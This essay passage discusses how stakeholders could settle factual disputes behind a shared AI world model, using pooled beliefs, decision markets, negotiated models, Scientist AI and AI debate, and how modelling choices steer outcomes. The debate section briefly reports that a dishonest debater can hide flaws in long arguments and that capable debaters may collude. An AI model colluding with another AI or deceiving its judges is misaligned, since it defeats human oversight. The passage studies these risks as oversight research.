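An added model can also cause a plan to be approved. For example, a fourth model might give inspections the same 20% chance of working but have the status quo end in a ruinous arms race worth 0. The treaty's worst case is still 6, and the status quo's worst case is now 0, so the solver approves the treaty. It could avoid this by approving the treaty only if it scores higher than the status quo in every model. The treaty would then be rejected again, because it scores 6 against 10 in the third model. But under this rule, each new model can only make approval harder.

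The parties therefore need rules for which models to admit. Economists have studied this choice most closely for groups whose members each have several priors. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine that France puts the probability of 4°C of warming under a European climate policy at 10% to 50%, while Britain puts it at 40% to 60%. They ask which probabilities the European Commission may use.

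If the Commission must accept any plan that both governments prefer under all their own probabilities, it may use only probabilities in the overlap, 40% to 50%. If it used 30%, for example, it would reject some plan that affects only Britain and looks good at every figure from 40% to 60% but bad at 30%. Britain would want that plan, and France would be indifferent.

The overlap rule prevents parties from adding models but lets each party remove them. If Britain announces that the chance is exactly 50%, the Commission has to use 50%, so a government gains influence by sounding certain. If France narrows its range to between 10% and 30%, no overlap remains, and the Commission can follow the rule only by giving one government's interests no weight. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* extends this result to a broader class of preferences, for which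 the planner generally has to ignore someone unless everyone considers the same distribution the *most* plausible.

Danan and colleagues' second rule requires the Commission to follow unanimous preferences only where both governments value the possible outcomes in the same way. This excludes agreements like the cake bet, and it lets the Commission use any weighted average of the governments' probabilities, from 10% to 60%. The rule still works when the governments' ranges don't overlap. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had reached a similar result for people who each hold a single probability, and that result is one of the main arguments for linear pooling. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that Brunnermeier and colleagues' belief-neutral test is a special case, in which the planner keeps all the averages.

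Alon and Gayer's *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) combines this approach with worst-case scoring. In its model, each member of society has one probability distribution, and society holds a set of them because its members disagree. The table's average of best and worst cases also has a basis in this literature. Danan and colleagues prove that nearly every consistent way of completing the ranking amounts to weighing a plan's worst score against its best, with weights that may differ from plan to plan. The treaty passes unless the worst case gets more than about 81% of the weight, so the parties would be arguing about how cautious to be instead of which model to use.

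The averaging rule allows the Commission to discard inconvenient models, since the Commission may use any part of the range. Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura try to prevent this in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. In their example, Ann and Bob would each gain 30 from a reform in one state of the world and lose 70 in the other, so the reform is worth trying only if the good state is at least 70% likely. Ann puts that likelihood at 60% to 80%, and Bob puts it at 20% to 30%. Neither can say that the reform is a good idea, yet a planner could use 80%, which the rule permits, and approve the reform.

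Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, for every way of picking one probability from each person, society must keep at least one average of those picked. If the picks are Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%, society must keep some figure between the two, so the planner can no longer approve the reform. In the treaty example, each party has a single figure, so one average of 90%, 40% and 20% is enough. The third party's model then has to be represented, but it doesn't give that party a veto.

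None of these rules involves checking a model against the facts. The parties could add a rule that drops any model that gave the observations so far less than, say, a hundredth of the probability the best model gave them. If Alice correctly expects 60% red readings and Bob expects 50%, the rule would remove Bob's model after about 230 readings on average. It would do little about models that differ only over events nobody has observed, and a party could still write a model that matches every past observation and predicts disaster if the treaty goes ahead.

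### When evidence brings beliefs together

The parties would need none of these formulas if their beliefs converged. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that people who share a prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. The theorem does not apply to Critch's owners, because they start from different priors. To see why it holds, suppose Ana and Ben share a prior, and it is common knowledge that she puts the chance of a dry summer at 80% and he puts it at 50%. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, what Ana has seen must lead her to 80%, or her figure would not be common knowledge. The chance of a dry summer, averaged over all these situations, is therefore 80%. The same argument for Ben makes it 50%. Both averages use the same prior and the same situations, so they must be equal, which is a contradiction.

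Ana and Ben can reach agreement without exchanging their evidence. They announce their figures in turn, and each works out from the other's figures what the other must have seen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, however complicated the question, they need at most some constant times $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability $1-\delta$. To come within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, the bound is on the order of a thousand messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recounts this result but drops its assumption of a common prior, because nobody can expect an AI to share one with every person it deals with.

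People with different priors can still converge if they observe the same events. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which events have probability zero, each should be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will merge as observations accumulate. This condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers events in the infinitely long run. Suppose Alice is certain that 60% of readings will be red in the long run, and Bob is certain that 50% will be. Each gives probability zero to what the other is certain of, so they will still disagree about the next reading after a million readings.

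A little doubt is enough to fix this. If Bob starts by giving Alice's model a 10% chance of being right, and it is right, then after about 230 readings he will typically give it more than 90% and expect 59% of the next readings to be red. But we can't tell from the theorem how long merging will take, and the stakeholders have to sign before any of the readings arrive.

Merging also brings agreement only about what the parties will observe. Suppose two governments each think there is a 50% chance that a rival is cheating on a treaty. A thinks an honest country passes an inspection 80% of the time and a cheating one 40% of the time. B thinks cheats prepare more carefully, so it reverses the two figures. Both give the rival a 60% chance of passing the first inspection, and their predictions for every later inspection will match too. But if the rival passes five in a row, A will put the chance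 of cheating at 3% and B will put it at 97%.

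## Who settles disputes about facts

Two governments can watch a rival pass the same five inspections and end up disagreeing about whether it is cheating, one 3% sure and the other 97% sure, because they interpret a pass differently. If the solver needs a single probability of cheating, somebody has to choose between those interpretations. Different proposals give that job to expert reviewers, betting markets, a jointly checked model or an AI.

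### Reviewing the model edit by edit

In the Open Agency Architecture, reviewers judge each edit to the world model. Dalrymple's version-control software tracks the edit's review status with each stakeholder and records where people have chosen to defer to each other. A small country without epidemiologists could therefore rely on a neighbour's verdict about the disease parts of the model and have its own engineers review the parts about dams. As a precedent for reviewing formal text on this scale, Dalrymple cites Google's codebase, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. He wants AI assistants to help people read the formal text, but he warns that reading an assistant's output can't replace understanding, since language models are often untruthful.

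The reviewers don't have to agree on a disputed edit, because the credal set can include both versions. A stakeholder who loses an argument can therefore keep its theory in the model and still vote against the finished plan.

The closest working example is probably the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its member governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and the scientists who wrote the report check that any new wording still matches it. Governments with opposite interests in oil have repeatedly agreed on a text this way, though the sessions often overrun and one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. They approve a few dozen pages every few years, far less than they would have to agree on for a model of the world economy.

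In the smaller system that Turan and colleagues sketched, a council of experts supplies the forecasts. They suggest starting with recurring decisions, such as funding rounds and quarterly plans. The system would plan many periods ahead but make a new plan at every decision. An expert whose forecast was rejected at one decision could then cite the results at a later one.

Dalrymple's later programme, Safeguarded AI, mostly avoided disputed facts. Its criteria for early applications excluded problems whose main difficulty was a lack of scientific consensus or detailed measurements, and systems too sensitive to their starting conditions to predict. Applications also needed an existing method to compare the new one against. A power grid meets these conditions, but the programme also considered epidemics and climate. After deployment, software would compare incoming data with the model and flag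 mismatches, and a backup policy would take over whenever the verifier could no longer certify the main policy.

### Betting on beliefs

Dalrymple suggests that forecasters predict outcomes while a wider group values them. This borrows from futarchy, in which citizens vote on goals and markets choose the policies. In Hanson's (2013) *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare afterwards, and that measurement settles the bets. Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against it and will make money if they are right.

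The usual design has two markets for each decision. In one, traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts the policy, and in the other, on what it will be if the government doesn't. The government adopts the policy if the first market's forecast is higher. Traders in the market for the option not chosen get their money back.

Ordinary prediction markets, where nobody acts on the price, have a good record. Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* cites a comparison in which betting markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections 451 times out of 596. At Hewlett-Packard, markets beat the official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), the Iowa Electronic Markets missed by an average of 1.33 percentage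 points on the eve of elections, and clearly beat the polls more than 100 days ahead. Hanson's paper notes that no study had directly compared markets with academic institutions, the alternative that Dalrymple's reviewers resemble.

Markets used to make decisions have a shorter record. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, let 162 social scientists trade on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up if repeated. The traders knew the organisers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. Of the top 12, 83% held up, compared with 33% of the bottom 12.

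Without the two random picks, a bet on any of the 17 studies in the middle could never have paid out, so traders would have concentrated on the studies they expected the rule to choose. The organisers also multiplied each study's payoff by the inverse of its chance of selection, a factor of 8.5 for the middle group.

The crypto network Optimism tried futarchy on grants in 2025. A market of 430 forecasters and the network's usual Grants Council each picked five of the same 22 projects, aiming for those that would attract the most deposits to the network over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market and the council agreed on two projects, and that the market's five gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst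 one.

Its forecasts for the five winners added up to a gain of about $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million. The forecasters were betting with play money, so an inflated prediction cost them nothing, and people connected to a project could help it win a grant by pushing its price up.

A member of the Grants Council objected, in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, that the winning outlier had lost deposits when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, and that most of the apparent growth came from rising prices. The council had also received no information about how the projects planned to use the money. Optimism replied that the council had been free to gather it. With only three projects on each side, the trial can't show which method is better, but it shows that a market can rank options usefully while badly misestimating the size of their effects. A bargaining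 solver needs accurate sizes because it multiplies expected gains.

Others are trying the idea with real money. Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* describes a pilot in which forecasters decide who gets two grants of $450,000. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted 22 online collectives whose decision markets together governed $50.5 million. Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies have run internal prediction markets with mixed results, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* notes that all these trials were small. Thirty years after first posting the proposal, Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* (2026) that it has been hard to find organisations willing to try it because their decision-making is usually political.

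Decision markets also have a problem that ordinary prediction markets don't. The price reflects what traders expect in the cases where the policy goes ahead, and those cases may differ from the others for reasons other than the policy's effects. Suppose traders are betting on the chance of war with and without a treaty, and both governments will see a secret intelligence report before deciding whether to sign. Half the time the report is reassuring and the risk of war is 2%. Otherwise the risk is 10%. The treaty has no effect on the risk, but the governments sign only if the report is reassuring. Honest traders will put the risk at 2% with the treaty and 10% without it, so the treaty appears to prevent four wars in five.

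The markets would get this right if governments settled bets only when a random draw had made the decision. A research project can leave two of its choices to chance, but governments won't let a random draw decide whether they sign a treaty.

Traders can also profit by steering the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) recounts Othman and Sandholm's result that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can gain by causing the worse option to win. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposal's author can make it look valuable to the market without creating that value, and concludes that a robust system still needs human reviewers to screen proposals. So the parties would still have to agree on the reviewers.

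### Letting rival models compete

The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023 as a more gradual route to the Open Agency Architecture, has no single world model for anyone to approve. The proposal compares it to the Web. Anybody can publish a model of one part of the world, such as a field or a city's power supply, and connect it to other models and to live data. Several models of the same thing can coexist, and each user picks the one that predicts best for them. People can compare models using a common score based on how well each one explains its data.

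The network never deletes content, so a party whose model loses can keep it online. If later data support that model, users can go back through the record and give it more weight. Users would also have *trust models*, which use a source's identity and past behaviour to estimate how likely it is to be wrong or dishonest. The proposers expect the network to become harder to corrupt as it grows, because bad models add noise without deleting good ones.

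The team has built a prototype called Fangorn. Each node of the program covered one piece of land, and the first users included farming and conservation projects in Colombia. A node combined the projects' reports with satellite images, predicted how the land would change, recommended actions where its model allowed, and shared what it learned with other nodes. The team reports that users wanted a production version but that it lacked the money to build one. The prototype left out the trust models and the system for paying people for knowledge, which would have had to handle disputes between parties with opposing interests. The pilot therefore gives little evidence about how well the design would settle such disputes.

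The network doesn't give a bargaining solver a single forecast either. If government A trusts one model of inspections and government B trusts another, the solver receives both. Scoring each side's plan by the model that side chose is own-belief scoring. A and B would share a forecast only if the data eventually led them to choose the same model.

### Models that rival governments accepted

Rival governments have sometimes settled factual disputes with a model that neither side controlled. The best-known case comes from the UN conference on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s. Companies hoped to mine metal-rich nodules from the deep seabed, and the conference had to decide what they would pay an international authority. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. Neither side knew how much a mine could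 pay and still be worth opening.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including J. D. Nyhart, had published a cost model of such a mine in 1978. It covered the stages from exploration to processing and estimated the return under any set of payments. According to Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes*, India's representative asked about the $60 million fee, and the model showed that paying it five years before a mine earned any revenue would make mining almost impossible. He said he would reconsider. The American delegates, who had relied mostly on information from mining companies, changed their position when the model showed that a mine could afford some initial fee.

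The model came from a US government research programme, Sea Grant, so developing countries had reason to distrust it. It probably helped that neither side welcomed its results and that delegates could try out their own proposals. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) studied four negotiations that used models and found that a model can help when it appears independent and credible. Negotiators can then change position because they accept a calculation, without appearing to concede to their opponents. He also warned that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

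The 1982 convention charged companies $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year until production began. After that, a company could pay either a charge on its output or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits, and the share rose with the mine's rate of return. A delegate who expected rich mines and a company that feared poor ones could both accept such terms. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius's later study of the deal considers how the parties differed in their probability estimates and attitudes to risk. So the negotiators used the model to agree on what a mine could pay under given conditions, without having to settle in the contract which conditions would occur.

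The agreement didn't last. Van Nijen, Van Passel and Squires (2018) write that many developed countries found the rules on seabed mining unacceptable, partly because of the payments, and a new agreement in 1994 dropped the detailed payment terms. The delegates had found the model persuasive, but that did not bind their governments, and the United States had changed government before the convention was finished.

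The International Seabed Authority later hired MIT again to study payments for the mining rules it is still negotiating. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares different ways of charging the companies. By then China and Germany had their own economic models. For a comparison that the International Seabed Authority (2022) published, the reviewers had no access to the Chinese model and had to rely on a data template that the Chinese team filled in. Outsiders can still find problems in a published model. Weeks before governments were due to resume negotiations, Thaler's marine science blog post *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (2024) described "puzzling" manganese prices in the version they had been using.

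The RAINS model had a more durable effect on European air pollution. Sulphur from power stations in one country was falling as acid rain in others. In 1985 many European governments agreed to a flat 30% cut, but Britain and Poland stayed out. The flat cut also didn't account for where the wind carried the sulphur, although a tonne does more damage in a sensitive lake than in the sea.

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, built the RAINS model in the 1980s. Scientific academies from both sides of the Cold War had founded the institute in 1972, so it belonged to neither bloc. RAINS combined each country's cost of reducing emissions, where the wind carried those emissions, and how much acid the soils and lakes below could absorb. It could then find the cheapest set of national emission cuts for a given level of protection. A shared European monitoring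 network supplied the wind calculations. Governments mapped their own sensitive ecosystems by a common method and could correct the figures for their own economies.

Negotiators also compared RAINS with two other models, from Stockholm and London, before they relied on its results. For the 1994 sulphur protocol, they started from a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between the acid falling in 1990 and what ecosystems could absorb. Countries promised cuts from 1980 levels that ranged from a few percent for Portugal and Greece to 87% for Germany. Britain accepted 80% by 2010. Several countries promised less than the model had recommended, so the parties used it as a common starting point for bargaining, but it did not determine the result. European sulphur emissions fell steeply afterwards, but much of the drop came from the collapse of heavy industry in the east and the switch from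 coal to gas.

In both cases, governments accepted the model after testing it themselves, and a party that disliked a result could challenge a particular number. The models also covered narrow subjects. A government could check the cost of a scrubber or the acid in a lake, but it would find it much harder to check a model of how its rival will behave.

### An AI as the judge

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of neutral party in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to favour either side. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty about the theories. The paper set out a research plan for a system that did not yet exist.

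To settle a factual dispute between two governments under the plan, the AI would have to decide how much weight to give each theory before seeing the evidence. Suppose it gives equal weight to both governments' accounts of the inspections. Both accounts predict the same number of passes, so five passes give it no reason to prefer one, and its estimate of the chance of cheating stays at 50%. It could improve this estimate with other evidence, such as how often countries later caught cheating had passed their inspections. A government that loses the dispute can offer new evidence or challenge a theory. But if it thinks the AI began with the wrong weights, the AI's answer gives it no reason to change its mind.

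In a 2024 paper, Bengio, Michael Cohen and others also showed how such a system might limit the risk of harm by checking each action against the most worrying hypothesis still plausible given the data. This resembles worst-case scoring over a credal set, with the data determining which models stay in the set.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims. A human judge, who knows less than either AI, picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so telling the truth would be the better strategy. In a dispute between governments, each side could have its own debater, and the loser could appeal by asking for another debate about the step it rejects.

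Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges who heard the debates answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help from the debaters. AI judges scored 76% and 48%. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat advice from a single AI on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

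*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, comes closer to a dispute about facts because its judges already had opinions. People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether disputed claims about it were true. Hearing two AIs argue made their judgements about 10% more accurate overall than hearing one. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics, whose initial beliefs conflicted with the evidence. Judges appointed by different governments could therefore hear the same debate and still disagree.

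Debate may also fail when the argument is long, because a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities along the way. Dalrymple thinks that two debaters with few constraints will probably collude once they become much more capable than people.

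### When the evidence won't arrive in time

If A and B disagree about how often a sensor fails, they can test it before they sign. Most of the procedures above work for a question like this, and testing will often be the easiest. It is harder to settle disputes about rare or distant events, or about what would have happened under a different decision.

Suppose A thinks the chance of a serious accident at a shared AI laboratory is 1% a year and B thinks it is 3%. If A is right, the logarithm of the odds in A's favour rises on average by

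$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.97} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.03} \approx 0.0092$$

a year. At that rate, it takes about 250 years for the record to favour A's figure by 10 to 1. With a hundred similar laboratories whose accidents are independent, it would take two and a half years. The parties can sometimes replace a rare event with a common one in this way, for example by counting near misses. They then have to agree on how a near miss turns into an accident, and that disagreement may be smaller.

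Markets are weak on events like these. A trader who thinks the chance is 1% when the price implies 3% has to tie up 97 cents to make an average profit of 2 cents. If the bet runs for ten years, the return is about 0.2% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the price can stay too high. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* examines one remedy, which is to pay interest on traders' stakes. The price can also be too low, because a bet that pays out after a catastrophe is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to be able to collect.

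There is some evidence that prediction markets overprice unlikely events. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) looked at 160 markets on the betting site Polymarket with prices up to 55 cents. The prices implied that 60 of the events would happen, and 50 did. That fits a bias economists have documented in horse racing for decades, but the paper says its sample is too small to establish it. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* quotes a warning against treating a price as definitive evidence about a scientific risk, since the price may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of the contract.

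Counterfactual questions are even harder to settle. If the governments sign the treaty, the arms race never happens, and every bet on who would win it is void. Optimism had a milder version of this problem, because its forecasters had to predict how much each project would grow *if it received a grant*. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* had to test separately whether the grants caused the growth, using a method that typically compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. The governments can't make such a comparison because there is only one treaty.

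Some recent markets pay traders according to what later traders believe instead of an observed outcome. But *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that traders in these self-resolving markets will be truthful only if they share a common prior. Stakeholders with a common prior would need the market much less. The Gaia Network proposal also leaves out knowledge that later observation can't correct, as irrelevant to the network's purposes. That excludes the forecast of what happens without a deal, which is often the most valuable one in a negotiation.

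Three of the procedures can still give an answer. Reviewers can keep both forecasts in the model, which makes the plan more cautious. Debaters can argue over the reasons for each forecast, and a judge can pick the better argument, although nobody will find out whether the judge was right. The governments can also adopt a jointly built model as a convention, as the delegates at the Law of the Sea conference did with a model of a hypothetical mine. They would trust its forecast of the race because they had checked its other parts, such as the cost of chips and the speed of recent progress. A Scientist AI could earn trust in a similar way by being right about many questions that do get settled, but its record on wheat prices would be only weak evidence that its forecast of a war is accurate.

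The governments might also be able to do without the forecast. The sulphur negotiators set their target using the acid that fell in 1990, which monitoring stations had measured, so the target didn't depend on what Europe would have looked like without a treaty. Two governments bargaining over a shared AI could likewise use today's shares of computing power as the disagreement point. Inspectors could check the figures, but a government that expects to overtake its rival in two years would have good reason to reject that baseline.

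## How control over the world model becomes control over the outcome

Changing the no-deal forecast can move four of ten units from one government to another, even if neither government's preferences change. Other parts of a shared model can affect the outcome in a similar way. The people who write the model decide which facts it contains, how it defines its terms and which numbers it uses, and the bargaining solver treats those choices as fixed.

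### A river that the model leaves out

Suppose governments A and B ask a jointly owned AI to plan a dam. Plan P scores 10 for A and 8 for B, plan Q scores 7 for each, and both governments score zero without a deal. Nash bargaining picks P because the product of its scores is 80, while Q's is 49. But P would dry out a river in B, which would lower B's score by 6, and the AI's world model doesn't include the river. With the river included, P scores 10 for A and 2 for B, for a product of 20, so Nash bargaining picks Q.

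This can happen without anyone lying. In the model that omits the river, P is better than Q for both governments, so B's own delegates would vote for P.

B can't protect itself by stating its wishes more carefully, because it has to state them in the model's language, which has no term for the river. The definition of a guaranteed safe system covers only effects that bear on the safety specification, so the model can meet it without including the river if no wish in the specification mentions the river.

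The AI services that search for gaps also work inside the current model. A modeller looking for astonishing events could not generate a dry riverbed, but it might find that water vanishes below the dam. A human expert could then ask where the water went.

Somebody also has to decide what the modellers work on first. Kolly and Segerie describe an agenda-setting system that recommends the next physical phenomenon to add to the model and the next moral wish to formalise. If the river stays at the bottom of that list until the vote, the model will omit it, just as if nobody had thought of it. Kolly and Segerie also say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would need to include.

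A model that a machine learns from data can omit the river even if nobody decides to leave it out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two situations can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a fact that matters for safety. The paper warns that this can happen in models that learn only what planning requires, such as the one inside MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. davidad cites MuZero as a precedent for planning with a separate world model, but notes that its designers did not train that model to be readable. A model trained only to predict the two governments' scores would not need to represent the river, because no score depends on it.

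The Safeguarded AI programme aims to avoid fixing the vocabulary in advance. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asks for a language in which experts can keep defining new kinds of things. B could then add the river at any time, but it would still have to notice the omission and persuade the reviewers to accept the addition.

Own-belief scoring gives B more protection, because each owner supplies their own model of the world. B's private model could include the river, and the solver would score P at 2 for B and choose Q. This works only if B knows about the river, and B could also include a river that doesn't exist.

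### When the model's concepts change

Adding a concept can change the meaning of wishes that people have already recorded. Kolly and Segerie compare the repair to "rebasing" in Git, a program that tracks versions of software. Rebasing takes changes made to an old version of a file and reapplies them to a newer one. If the two versions clash, Git stops so that a person can resolve the conflict, but a wish can change its meaning without any visible clash.

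Suppose B has recorded a wish that a lake should keep at least 1,000 tonnes of fish. The modellers later split "fish" into salmon and trout, and a plan would leave 700 tonnes of salmon and 500 of trout. If the wish covers both, the plan meets it. If B meant only salmon, because its villages live on salmon, the plan falls 300 tonnes short. The old model gave B no way to say which it meant, so whoever translates the wish into the new model decides whether the plan is allowed.

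The AI researcher Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an "ontological crisis" in 2011. He proposed translating goals automatically by finding the map between old and new states that best preserves how one state leads to another. Such a map could show that salmon and trout both used to count as fish, but not which of them B cares about.

The parties also need a rule for whether B's old wish stays in force until B approves its translation. If the old wish lapses, every revision of the model weakens B until its officials catch up. If it stays in force, B can hold up a revision that everyone else needs. To speed up approval, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications disagree. B would then choose between two pictures of the lake instead of two formulas. That is manageable for one lake, but a small government with thousands of recorded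 wishes might end up approving translations it hasn't read.

### What counts as harm, and how much of it

Suppose the stakeholders agree that no plan may have more than a one-in-10,000 chance of harming somebody. Which plans are allowed then depends on the world model's definition of "harm".

One definition, from Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, limits the probability that the AI harms a person who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. Suppose an AI could save a village from a flood by opening a gate, but leaves the gate shut. The village would have flooded without the AI, so under this definition the AI has harmed nobody. If the definition instead compares the AI with a competent human operator, the flood counts as harm, even though the forecast of the water is the same.

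Dalrymple's choice of boundaries has a similar effect. He wanted to express most wishes as limits on crossing boundaries, such as the boundary of a person's body. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explainer, he notes that this approach could probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. He chose it for safety, since an AI that may not cross the boundary also may not interfere with people's bodies. But a country with an ageing population and little violence would get less from this approach than a country at war.

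A treaty that limits the yearly risk of death to "one in 10,000" also needs to say whether that means each person's risk or the chance that anyone dies. In a village of 5,000 people, the first allows an average of one death every two years, while the second allows one every 10,000 years. If the treaty doesn't specify, whoever writes the code chooses between limits that differ by a factor of 5,000.

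Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases. A designer can replace it with something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions, but a strong optimiser may then find plans that lower the measure without reducing the harm, such as closing the hospital. A neural network could instead learn the concept from examples people labelled, but then the choice of labellers would affect what the network classifies as harm.

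One response is to set limits cautious enough to exclude all harm, even if they also exclude some harmless plans. This mostly prevents anyone from using a definition to hide harm, but the limits can restrict some stakeholders more than others. For example, a rule against changing the flow of any river would protect B from plan P but would also stop A from irrigating its own fields.

### Whether the facts can come first

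Dalrymple's design separates the model's predictions from the stakeholders' judgments of how much they care about each outcome. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can fully separate the two.

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

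Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the problem begins earlier, when scientists collect and describe their data. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and calling them cancerous risks regulating a chemical too strictly, while calling them harmless risks missing a danger to the public.

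Douglas also discussed how scientists extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Suppose a factory in A exposes people in B to one-fiftieth of the dose that gives 1% of them cancer. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, it is 2 in 10,000, and the treaty's limit bans the factory. If the dose is below a threshold under which the chemical is harmless, the risk is zero and the factory stays open. When the data can't settle which dose-response curve is right, the choice of curve determines whether the treaty protects A's jobs or B's health.

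Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to the people who will bear the consequences, who may want to use the same batch of vaccine for different purposes. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability, such as 2 in 10,000, has accepted the hypothesis that the figure is right. Douglas's slides add to the difficulty, because somebody has to classify them before there is any probability to report.

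Gregor Betz defended the separation again in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. They could report that the risk is 2 in 10,000 if it is proportional to the dose and zero if there is a threshold above this dose. A credal set does much the same, because it keeps both curves in the model.

Betz's reply works well for an adviser, whose readers can weigh the hedges for themselves, but less well for a solver, which has to treat the factory as either legal or illegal. If the limit has to hold under every curve, the solver bans the factory. If the stakeholders use an average, somebody has to weight the curves. Still, keeping both curves lets the stakeholders see that they are choosing how cautious to be, whereas modellers who pick one curve and report "zero" make that choice for everyone.

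### Numbers inside a readable model

In a footnote in the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple warns that bias can enter a readable model's structure as well as its parameters, and one of his examples is the dynamics of crime. The footnote is attached to one of his criteria for early applications, which is that each should have unbiased data, no reason to expect language models to bring in bias from internet text, or a plan to prevent it.

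In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this can happen by running a published predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates of drug use were similar for both groups. The police had recorded more drug crimes in the neighbourhoods they patrolled most, and the algorithm used those records as if they covered all drug crime.

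Governments have also changed policy by changing the settings of a model that everyone can read. The United States decides whether climate rules are worth their cost using the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration's estimate was around $50. The first Trump administration kept the same three computer models but counted only damage inside the United States and gave future damage less weight, which lowered the estimate to between $1 and $7. In 2023 the Biden administration used newer research, gave future damage more weight, and arrived at about $190.

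Economists could see all of these changes, and critics attacked them publicly. Openness did not prevent the changes, because a new administration had the authority to choose the settings. Two of the settings express values as much as facts, since they determine how much foreigners and future people count. In a bargain among governments, such settings belong in the stakeholders' utilities, where each government can choose its own.

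The AI modellers would make many smaller choices that nobody debates in public. The thesis proposes that they extract parameters from spreadsheets and charts, and suggest corrections that make the data "consistent and plausible". If most rivers in a region are full and one gauge reads nearly empty, a program might treat the low reading as a sensor fault and correct it, and B would lose its evidence. A log of every correction would help B find the change, if B had a reason to look for it.

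The same model produces the reports that stakeholders read before they vote. The report on plan P would show gains of 10 and 8 but omit the river, so the vote would not correct the omission. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that evaluating a system with a world model provides good evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system. Reports can also affect what people ask for next. If every report measures an orchard's health by soil moisture, Ana may start asking for soil moisture and forget to mention the birds. A second report based on different data would reduce this influence.

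### Steering what AI systems say is true

Nobody has yet bargained over a formal world model. But governments and companies already influence what AI systems present as fact, though the effects of this influence are easier to measure than its causes.

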